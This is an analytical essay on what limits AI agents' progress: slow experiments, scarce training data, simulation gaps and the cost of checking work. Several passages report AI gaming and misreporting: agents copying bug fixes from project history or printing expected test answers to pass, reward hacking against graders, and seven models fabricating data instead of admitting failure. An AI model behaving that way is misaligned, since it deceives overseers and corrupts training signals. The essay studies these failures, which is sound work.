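Two cases from September 2026 show how much the wait for results can vary within biology. In the first, researchers at Anthropic set around 950 Claude agents to work on a huge DNA database (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for enzymes that typically copy RNA into DNA. One of the top candidates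 was an unfamiliar family of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was next to a row of repeated DNA that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

AI agents found a new enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats in a 21-hour search, but nobody knew what the system did. Yoon and colleagues found that the repeats are highly active when the virus infects a bacterium, which is a clue to their function. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes that function as "still unknown", and it was still unknown two weeks later, when CNN published Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The agents could find the repeats quickly because the DNA was already in the database, but finding out what the repeats do requires experiments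 on living cells.

Two weeks is a very short time in biology, so this case can't show how long the second step will take. The 21 hours may also leave out some of the work behind the first step. Hunt reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

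The second case is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026), which used generative AI to develop the drug, announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test that usually comes before approval. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China, give each the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how quickly their lung capacity declines.

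The 320 patients can take part at the same time, but each needs 52 weeks, so the last to join determines when the trial ends. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. In three years, a time horizon that doubled every four months would grow 512-fold, while an agent that had to learn drug development from approvals alone would get one result from this drug.

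### Can a better experimenter wait less?

The best-known reply is that a more intelligent experimenter needs fewer experiments and can make them faster. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that waiting sets some limit, and give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. If an unavoidable wait takes up a fraction *w* of each round, faster thinking can speed up the rounds by at most a factor of 1/*w*. A wait that takes up a third of the round therefore limits the gain to a factor of three. Yudkowsky and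 Soares reply that a good thinker would notice this and start working on shortening the wait.

One way to do so is to run many tests at once. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude models designed small proteins to latch onto 15 targets, an early step in making some drugs. Outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs, and 354 worked, with at least one success against 14 of the targets. Claude did the design work in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, whereas specialists have historically taken weeks or months per target. But the laboratory tests still take weeks. If a specialist needed six weeks for the design and the laboratory needed three for the tests, cutting the design to two days would make the round about 2.7 times as fast, and cutting it to two minutes would raise that only to about three times.

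In the same experiment, about 27% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. By the formula above, a pass/fail test provides up to 0.84 bits at a 27% success rate, compared with 0.54 bits at 12.5%, the midpoint of the typical range. Choosing better designs to test therefore produced more working proteins and could also provide about 50% more information per test. That gain is far too small to make up for a wait thousands of times as long.

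Running tests in parallel saves the most time when problems are rare but don't take long to develop. Suppose a fault shows up once in a million miles of driving. Engineers need about three million miles without it to be 95% confident that a fix has made it rarer. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would take 30 days, and ten thousand cars would take three. The larger fleet would also put ten times as many cars with an unproven fix on public roads.

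Extra patients can't speed up a drug trial so easily. Suppose the benefit of rentosertib builds up steadily. After 13 weeks, the difference between treated and untreated patients would be a quarter of what it would be after 52. If patients' results varied as much at 13 weeks as at 52, the trial would need 16 times as many people to detect the difference, or 5,120 instead of 320. Recruiting them could take longer than the 39 weeks saved, and the shorter trial would miss any harm that appeared after week 13.

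Another way is to find a faster measure that predicts the slow one. The rentosertib trial, for example, measures lung capacity instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But a convenient measure can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that Second Thoughts quotes, give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Developers must compare a quick measure with the slow outcome to find out whether it is reliable, but if it is, they can then use it thousands of times without waiting. However, an agent training on the measure may learn to exploit its flaws, and developers then have to check it again.

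Sometimes existing data contains the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested the theory during the 1919 solar eclipse, so a careful physicist didn't need to wait for the eclipse. The Claude agents that found the CRISPR-like repeats also worked from existing data. But astronomers had spent years making the observations of Mercury that Einstein used. Nobody has comparable records of what the new enzyme system does, or of what a new drug does to people over a year.

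An engineer can also skip a test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works well when there are two possibilities and a spare clock is cheap. It's less useful in medicine, because a doctor can't give a patient ten drugs in the hope that one works.

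Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example, the Human Genome Project, supports both sides. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years, but it took thirteen, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two, using better methods and equipment. They see this as people finding a bottleneck and removing it. But the better methods came after eleven years of work, and the project took only 13% less time than planned. A much faster thinker might have reached those methods sooner, though it would still have had to build and test the equipment.

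The reply is most convincing when people, rather than physical processes, cause the delay. In the second part of Anthropic's study, Claude analysed a chemical sample in 23 minutes using a laboratory's raw files. Each measurement took the instruments only a few minutes, but the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. Such a delay is fairly standard, because chemists analyse samples one at a time and other work comes up. Faster analysis could remove nearly all of it. Busy people may cause much of the delay that seems to come from physical processes, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

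### Where the wait matters

The speed limit is therefore a strong objection to the idea that agents will soon be superhuman at everything, because medicine, farming and public policy all depend on slow results. It gives much less reason to doubt fast progress in programming and the parts of AI research that a computer can test in minutes. Cotra worries that companies will use those fields, along with simulations, to build a system that can learn almost anything from a few examples, and only then apply it to the outside world. Narayanan agrees that convincing simulations would be evidence against the speed limit, as would skills learned in games carrying over well to open-ended tasks.

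Some dangerous skills also have fast feedback. An agent trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked. Criminals don't have to wait for a regulator's approval, and Cotra points out that regulation and people's preferences hold back helpful uses of AI more than harmful ones.

Even where waiting for real-world results slows agents down, it doesn't necessarily make them safer, because people have to wait for the same results. If an agent's medical advice does harm only after several years, its developers will also need several years to notice. Narayanan hopes that weaker systems will spread first and cause smaller problems, giving society time to build defences against stronger ones. That requires people to use the weaker systems in the real world and track what goes wrong. If a company keeps its agents inside its own computers until they are very capable,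 society may get no warning, even if real-world results are as slow to arrive as ever.

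## Can simulation and synthetic data replace real-world practice?

A company that keeps its agents inside its own computers doesn't have to wait for harvests or patients, but it still needs to give them something to practise on. It could use simulations, such as an online shop with invented customers. It could also use synthetic data, which is training material that an AI produces, such as worked solutions to problems it made up. If these are good enough, agents could become better than people at most jobs before anyone outside the company has used them. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argued in May 2026 that this won't happen. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued the opposite in September.

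### Nothing to practise on

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that superhuman AI research would lead to superhuman ability at everything else. He argues that models get good at what developers let them practise, and that developers add new tasks slowly. At Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, an engineer spends about a week on each one, and each is meant to fix a single failure that someone noticed in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skill at one task doesn't spread far to others by itself.

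Reed thinks AI companies lack practice material for most jobs. The internet is full of advice about negotiating and raising money, but it has hardly any step-by-step records of people doing these things. Learning from this advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) explains that good records are scarce even in programming. To turn past work into a training task, a developer needs the original working environment, a statement of the goal, the tools used and a way to grade the result. Programmers save most of this out of habit. Yet just over 90,000 proposed changes to twelve projects yielded only 2,294 usable tasks, about 2.5%, for SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. Experienced programmers later reviewed 1,699 of those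 tasks and flagged more than two-thirds for removal. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 of the original changes would make a sound task, and most other professions have no comparable collection of records to start with.

The usual answer is that better learning methods will need less data. Reed replies that even a method that learns a thousand times as much from each record can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

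This is the least secure step in the argument, because "no records" describes what companies have today. They could go out and make some.

### Why not simulate the rest?

Reed expects simulations to fail for two reasons. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business of building training environments, heard an example. A coding agent that has to fix a bug may search the project's saved history for a later version in which a programmer has already fixed it. The agent then copies the fix and passes the tests, which raises its score without making it any better at repairing software.

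Developers can catch this trick because they know what a real repair looks like. Reed worries about tasks where nobody in the data centre knows what success looks like. If automated researchers wanted to find out whether a new learning method makes a model a better politician, they would have only a test they designed themselves, and they would keep whatever raised the score. Reed notes that even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

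His other reason is that nobody can look up what customers will pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, because customers don't know themselves until somebody offers it to them. Reed borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have to invent the answer. An isolated data centre would then produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which systems keep improving on their makers' tests without getting much better at anything else.

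*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people across 165 airline and shopping tasks. The tasks came from a customer-service exercise in which a language model usually plays the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of objecting. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better.

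However, the people were acting out written instructions, so the experiment tested how customers talk, not what they would buy. Reed's point about preferences is harder to test and probably right, but it applies to human newcomers too. Someone opening a first restaurant can't know beforehand what the neighbourhood wants, yet some owners work it out within weeks. So an AI probably needs contact with the market, but not necessarily years of it.

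### Practising on the company itself

Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), accepts that today's methods would need enormous amounts of data to learn every job, and that a lack of data might significantly delay the day when AI matches human AI researchers. But he expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. As in *AI 2027*, AI would master AI research and find a far more sample-efficient way of learning before it turned to law or logistics, so he doesn't expect companies to teach it every job with today's methods.

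Much of Reed's argument doesn't apply to AI research, because AI companies do AI research themselves. If agents design experiments badly, the company can see this, write exercises that target the weakness and try the agents again on real experiments. Reed makes a similar exception for coding, where Anthropic is its own customer. But he told Transformer that AI research also takes judgement about which ideas are promising, coordination across dozens of projects and the ability to run huge computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge is only in people's heads. Agents could practise these things inside the company too, though finding out that a research direction was bad takes much longer than finding out that a test failed.

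For the later step, Davidson relies on his view that a good learning method carries over to new fields even when a trained network doesn't. He would have companies develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or a large online game, and refine it until it works on those too. The method would still need real data from each new job, but no more than a person needs.

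### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson thinks companies could collect that data quickly if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That makes about 333 years of work, which he rounds to 300. If a person takes three years to learn the job well, the recordings contain about a hundred times as much experience as one trainee gets.

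So the plan could work with a learner a hundred times less efficient than a person, but probably not with today's models. According to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter version, their training text is roughly 100,000 to a million times what a person processes in a lifetime. This is only a rough guide, because it compares whole educations rather than the learning of a single job. But a learner with anything like that gap could go through all 300 years and still be a beginner, so the plan depends on AI finding the better method first.

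Better learning also wouldn't make up for what the recordings leave out. Each lasts at most four months, so a thousand recordings of shipbuilders might cover every stage of the work, but none would show both an early design decision and the trouble it caused two years later. The camera plan therefore suits jobs whose results arrive within weeks.

Recordings also take work to use. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. This gives Davidson some support, but Lorica points out that every such system needs substantial machinery to make human experience usable. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round of training would fail, and that such small frictions would add several years.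 Both Reed's view and Davidson's expectation that a human-like learner could cope with messy recordings are hunches.

### Would companies share their data?

Davidson is less sure that companies would allow the recording. Their data may be their main advantage over rivals, and AI developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on it. He expects money to overcome most of this resistance. An AI that learned from a firm's data could be worth far more across the economy than the firm could ever earn, so a developer could offer the firm more than all its expected future profits. Or the developer could train a private version for that firm alone. The firm would keep its advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than from pooled data.

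In another footnote, Davidson shows how a sale that would benefit everyone can still fall through. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them instead of $2, so no pair wants to go first. Even if all three agree to split the $9 equally, each could get $4 instead of $3 by backing out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

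Some data owners are already getting offers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data trade, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for some single records of user behaviour, and up to about 10,000 for a complete record of someone doing a piece of work. When the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at the AI company DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend advised the founder to stop making products and sell data, and the founder was tempted. This shows that developers will pay, but Davidson's holdouts might still refuse, since a bank or a drug company has more to lose.

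### Inventing something nobody has written about

Davidson grants that data problems would slow the explosion itself, and he calls one of them a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, as well as from the original paper. When AI invents a successor, no such material will exist. AI might then be as good as people at using the techniques it inherited but worse at using its own inventions, until it has generated a large and varied set of examples or learned to manage without one.

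Two experiments with obscure programming languages give some idea of how much worse models might do on unfamiliar tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave leading models 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but in five rare languages no model solved more than about 11%, even with the documentation and a few rounds of error messages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let agents edit files and run as many trial programs as they liked in four of those languages. GPT-5.4, one of the models that had done badly in the first experiment, solved 99.7% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%, and the weakest of the six agents solved 11%.

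A strong agent can therefore master a barely documented tool if it can experiment freely. But on the two hardest languages, the best agents mostly wrote Python programs to produce the unfamiliar code for them. When the researchers banned this, the two leaders dropped from 64 and 79 solved problems to fewer than 30 each in one language. An agent working on a replacement for the transformer might not have a similar way to rely on what it already knows. Testing code in a toy language also takes almost no resources, whereas testing a new training method uses scarce computing power.

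The same study found a way for one AI to teach another, which helps Davidson's argument. Written advice based on the best agents' work didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 of 80 problems with or without it, but a small library of working helper code raised its score to 64. Leaving tools for the next model is also much less work than writing a million tutorials. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 problems even with the library.

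Davidson's other slowdown comes at what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the point where training data is as good as the best human experts can make it. Developers currently improve their data by getting it from experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the ceiling, AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking about each one for a long time or by setting itself harder exercises. Davidson thinks it can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but he expects progress to be slower above the ceiling than below it.

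### Would the explosion still accelerate?

According to Davidson, these problems make every step longer without stopping the acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, which is still a quarter as long.

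This is correct if the slowdown multiplies the length of every step by the same factor, but other kinds of slowdown behave differently. Suppose four steps would last 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months without any slowdown. If each also requires a month of collecting fresh data from outside the company, they last 5, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and no later step can take less than a month. If instead the paradigm tax doubles with each invention, because each is stranger than the last, the doubling cancels the halving and every step takes four months.

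Davidson expects a constant factor because the second step lacks human data to the same degree as the first. This reasoning is convincing for the ceiling, which AI passes only once, but it less clearly applies to the tax, which could grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about. The tax could also shrink, since each generation should need fewer examples to learn than the last, and Davidson expects AI to eliminate it eventually.

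He also says he would be surprised if all this made the explosion take more than twice as long. He doesn't derive the figure, which depends on how much of today's software progress comes from better data and how much the improvement in data slows. Suppose half of progress comes from better data and half from better methods. If data stopped improving, progress would continue at half speed, and the explosion would take twice as long. If data accounted for 80% of progress and improved at a quarter of its former rate, the overall pace would fall to 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of what it was, and the explosion would take two and a half times as long.

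Davidson thinks a large share of the measured gains may come from data, and Reed cites two researchers who attribute most of them to it, so the guess may be wrong. In its favour, developers in many fields have been approaching the ceiling for some time without obviously slowing down. Two and a half times five months is also only about a year, so an error in this figure would hardly matter if Davidson is right about everything else.

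### What the builders say

People who make training environments mostly describe the work as slow and expensive. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which supplies several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that the company's exercises on resisting hidden malicious instructions depend on specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many" of them to hire. He warned that companies that rush will "just produce slop".

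Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. He says people are still essential because a model can't reliably grade work at the limit of its own ability and might get half of the grading criteria wrong. Foody has a financial interest in this claim because he sells those experts' time. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficulty is in managing them and checking their work.

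Foody also described a result that supports Davidson a little. Training an open model on 1,800 expert-built tasks raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, and some of the improvement carried over to other tests of professional work. The computing cost about $500,000, and the tasks would have cost another $3.6 million at the $2,000 each that Foody mentions for legal work. So 1,800 examples can teach a model a good deal, but they are expensive, and a model that scores 26.6% still isn't much use for legal work.

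Cybersecurity is different because, as Foody pointed out, it often doesn't need experts to grade the agents. One agent can attack a system while another defends it, though people are still useful for designing realistic systems to attack. A company could therefore train agents to be extremely good at hacking long before it could simulate a law firm, so Reed's argument gives little reason to worry less about hacking.

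### The big world

Richard Sutton, who with David Silver forecast an era of learning from experience, rejects synthetic data altogether, calling it "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed, the co-founder of his new company Oak Lab, base this on their big world hypothesis. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the hypothesis is that the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. More computing power doesn't close the gap, because the world, which is full of other agents, becomes more complex at the same time. A simulation is also smaller than the world, so an agent can't learn from it what an investor is thinking or how the motors in a particular robot will wear.

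The interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers at these companies have to keep finding and correcting the simulation's errors, so the companies still depend on people and the real world.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the rival hypothesis that models converge on the same picture of reality as they grow larger and learn to solve more tasks. If so, an agent trained on a rich enough set of simulations would automatically be ready for the real world.

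Sutton and Javed have a strong case against trying to simulate everything in advance, but Davidson doesn't propose that. He wants a learner that picks up each job from real examples, which is also what Oak Lab hopes to build. Javed even approves of simulators, as long as the agent builds them from its own experience and keeps correcting them. The human brain is also far smaller than the world, yet it needs only modest practice to learn most jobs. The remaining dispute is whether AI can discover such a learner while practising mainly on artificial tasks.

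### Does simulated practice transfer?

Recent experiments suggest that simulated practice transfers quite well if it is varied enough. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 automatically generated software environments. Training on only ten made agents much worse, probably because they adapted too closely to those ten. Training on 100 greatly improved their results on outside tests, and training on 526 improved them further. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a small model trained on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four kinds improved more at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

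*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports the most useful result for Davidson. Agents that practised on synthetic experience before training in the environment where they would work did over 40% better than agents trained only in that environment, and needed less than a tenth as much data from it. Davidson's plan depends on agents learning this way, from a lot of synthetic practice and a little real practice.

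But in most of these studies, the "real" environment is another piece of software, with no real customers who might leave. *AnyTask* (2025) is a tougher test because its robots trained only on synthetic data and then handled a range of tasks in the physical world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still finds a substantial gap between synthetic environments and reality, and warns that agents can learn habits that work only in the simulation.

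In September, Patel (2026) asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might excel at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment and still fail elsewhere, which is close to Reed's prediction. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

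### What would settle it

Transformer traces the disagreement to how much real-world data an AI needs, which people can measure. They could take a learning method that a company developed on digital tasks, apply it to a profession it has never trained on, and count the real cases it needs before paying clients rate its work as highly as an experienced professional's. They could then repeat the test with a series of other professions, and again with the next version of the method. Clients have to judge the work because Reed expects the company's own tests to mislead it.

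Reed's view implies that models will need about as many cases to learn their tenth profession as their first, and that their scores inside the company will rise faster than clients' ratings. If Davidson is right, the number of cases needed will fall towards the number a human trainee sees, even if the company has had little contact with the outside world. AI companies are buying more and more expert time, which is consistent with both views. They would do this if every skill had to be taught separately, but also if each hour taught their models more than the last. Only the number of cases needed per profession can therefore be used to distinguish the two views.

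## What does it cost to check an agent's work?

Asking paying clients to rate an AI's work is slow and expensive, but most professions have no cheap alternative. Verification means checking whether work is correct or good enough to use. Developers need it during training because they can reward good work only if they can recognise it. Users need it to find an agent's mistakes before they rely on its work. If checking takes a lot of human time, a faster agent may not save much time overall.

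### What a wrong reward teaches

Suppose the calendar agent makes sixteen attempts to fix its leap-year bug. Three succeed, and a fourth adds code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. All four pass the tests, so training reinforces this reward hacking as strongly as a real repair. Because the trick works every time and only one in five honest attempts succeeds, it will tend to replace honest attempts over many rounds of training.

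Random grading mistakes do much less damage than mistakes an agent can learn to exploit. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on one attempt in five, good work receives an average score of 0.8 and bad work 0.2, so training still favours good work, but the agent improves more slowly. A grader that is wrong 1% of the time can do more harm if the agent learns to produce the kind of work it misjudges. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research on reward models, which are neural networks that learn to score work as people would. That research found that when developers optimise hard enough for a reward model's score, the true quality of the work peaks and then falls.

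Bad behaviour may also spread between agents. Chen and colleagues cite research on how corruption in self-modifying agents can become permanent, reinforce itself and spread through a whole population of agents.

That would make spot checks less useful. A manager who examined a few agents and found them honest could not assume that the rest were honest, or even that those few would still be honest a week later.

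### How much time can an agent save?

A simple model shows how checking limits the gains from using an agent. Suppose a person needs *H* hours for a task, checking the agent's attempt takes *v* hours, and the agent is right with probability *p*. The person always spends *v* hours checking and, if the attempt is wrong, does the whole task as well. The expected human time is therefore *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*, and the person works faster by a factor of

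*H* / (*v* + (1 − *p*)*H*).

This can never exceed *H*/*v*, however good the agent is. For an eight-hour task, the speed-ups are:

| Chance that the agent is right | Checking takes 2 hours | Checking takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 2.9 times | 8.9 times |
| 100% | 4 times | 80 times |

If each check takes two hours, the agent saves time only when it is right more than a quarter of the time. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, cutting the check to one hour makes the person 4.4 times as fast, a bigger speed-up than a perfect agent would give with two-hour checks.

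In this model, the person catches every mistake, which is too optimistic. The agent also gets only one try, and a wrong attempt is worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If the agent can keep trying, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the person spends *v*/*p* hours on average. At *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, that is four hours, a speed-up of 2 instead of 1.33. The model also leaves out the time it takes to explain the task.

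Retrying matters most when a computer does the checking. Checking then takes almost no human time, so an agent that fails 999 times out of 1,000 can still be extremely useful if its attempts are cheap to run.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics comes closest to this. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to read all of it to know it is valid. This can save a lot of work, since reading a million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about five weeks. The AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof.

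Nobody had to check the proof by hand, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof of the 167-year-old problem the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks, which also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. People still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

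AI has progressed very quickly in mathematics. Hall and Myers (2026) describe it as solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip" in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* This is probably partly because mathematical results take little effort to check, though mathematics also needs no laboratories or customers.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not what the theorem means in practice. If an agent proves that a new attack breaks a simplified version of a code that banks use, cryptographers still have to decide whether the attack threatens the real code.

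An agent can make progress using scores from a computer, even without a proof. Chen and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that proposes programs, has a computer score each one and builds on the best. Google has used AlphaEvolve's discoveries to schedule work in data centres and speed up calculations for AI, so better checking of this kind can contribute to further AI development.

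### Code that passes its tests

Software tests take almost as little effort as proof checking, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much such tests miss. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them.

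The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as a perfect score and adjusted the AI results accordingly. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

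In the cost model, suppose a company thinks its agent is right 90% of the time because its code passes the tests that often. If maintainers would accept only half of that code, the true figure is 45%, and the speed-up on an eight-hour task with a two-hour review falls from 2.9 to 1.25. But if the rejected changes only need tidying, and the person could fix any of them in an hour, the speed-up would be 3.1, so it depends heavily on how bad the rejected work is.

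The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests but only about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. At one doubling every four months, the difference is less than a year of progress. The objection would be much stronger if the gap were growing, but the data were too noisy to show whether it was.

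Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works equally well. An agent trained on such a test would lose reward for good work. This seems less common than tests accepting faulty solutions. In a small sample, METR found that tests had rejected valid repairs for only 1 of 27 bugs.

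### Reports and conversations

Checking a report takes longer than checking code because a report can't be run. If it contains fifty factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up, the check takes more than four hours and won't reveal what the agent left out. A well-written report may be harder to check than a clumsy one because its mistakes are less obvious.

Chen and colleagues describe ResearchArena, an experiment in which coding agents carried out whole research projects and wrote them up. When automated reviewers read only the papers, the best agent's work scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers who also looked at the underlying code and results found those scores too generous. In a separate test, researchers gave seven models tasks that lacked the necessary data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that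 they couldn't do the task, and differed only in whether they disclosed the fabrication.

Companies can still train agents on work like this if they pay for several kinds of checking. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery that learns from its own mistakes. No program can certify that a whole conversation went well, so *CARE* combines several partial checks. An outside AI model inspects conversations around the clock. In simulations, software checks the order records to see whether a refund really happened, regardless of what the agent told the customer. A person approves each new version.

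Over five rounds, the agent's rate of bad conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace, was 4.60%. The agent's final rate may overstate how much it improved, because it trained on failures the inspectors had identified. Customer satisfaction is better evidence, and it rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to about the same level.

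The first trained version completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model, but the inspectors also found more failures in its conversations. If Jiang and colleagues had relied on the simulation alone, they would have thought the training had simply worked.

### Which research is worth doing?

Even experts have trouble agreeing on which research proposals are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments. At first the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement reached 68% on the judgements they felt strongly about. It rose to 77% when only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale were counted.

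That left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' choice 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers had discussed the proposals first. On pairs that answered different research questions, Fable 5 picked the experts' choice 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues expect future models to close the gap.

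Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is hard to rank the models.

Other tests gave similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chances of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were bad ideas rather than neglected good ones. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 leading models judge 1,099 real proposals before anyone spent money on them. According to Chen and colleagues, the models were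 consistently too optimistic.

Models do better when the question is narrower. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline on "experimental research taste", the ability that *TasteVal* (2026) measures. So models have some research judgement, but they seem to be weakest at deciding what is worth studying, which is also the hardest part to check.

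Long-term strategy is even harder to check. If an agent writes a ten-year plan for a company, the full results won't be known for ten years, and nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out. The directors can check the plan's arithmetic in an afternoon, but they would learn very little from that about whether to follow it.

### Why checking limits self-improvement

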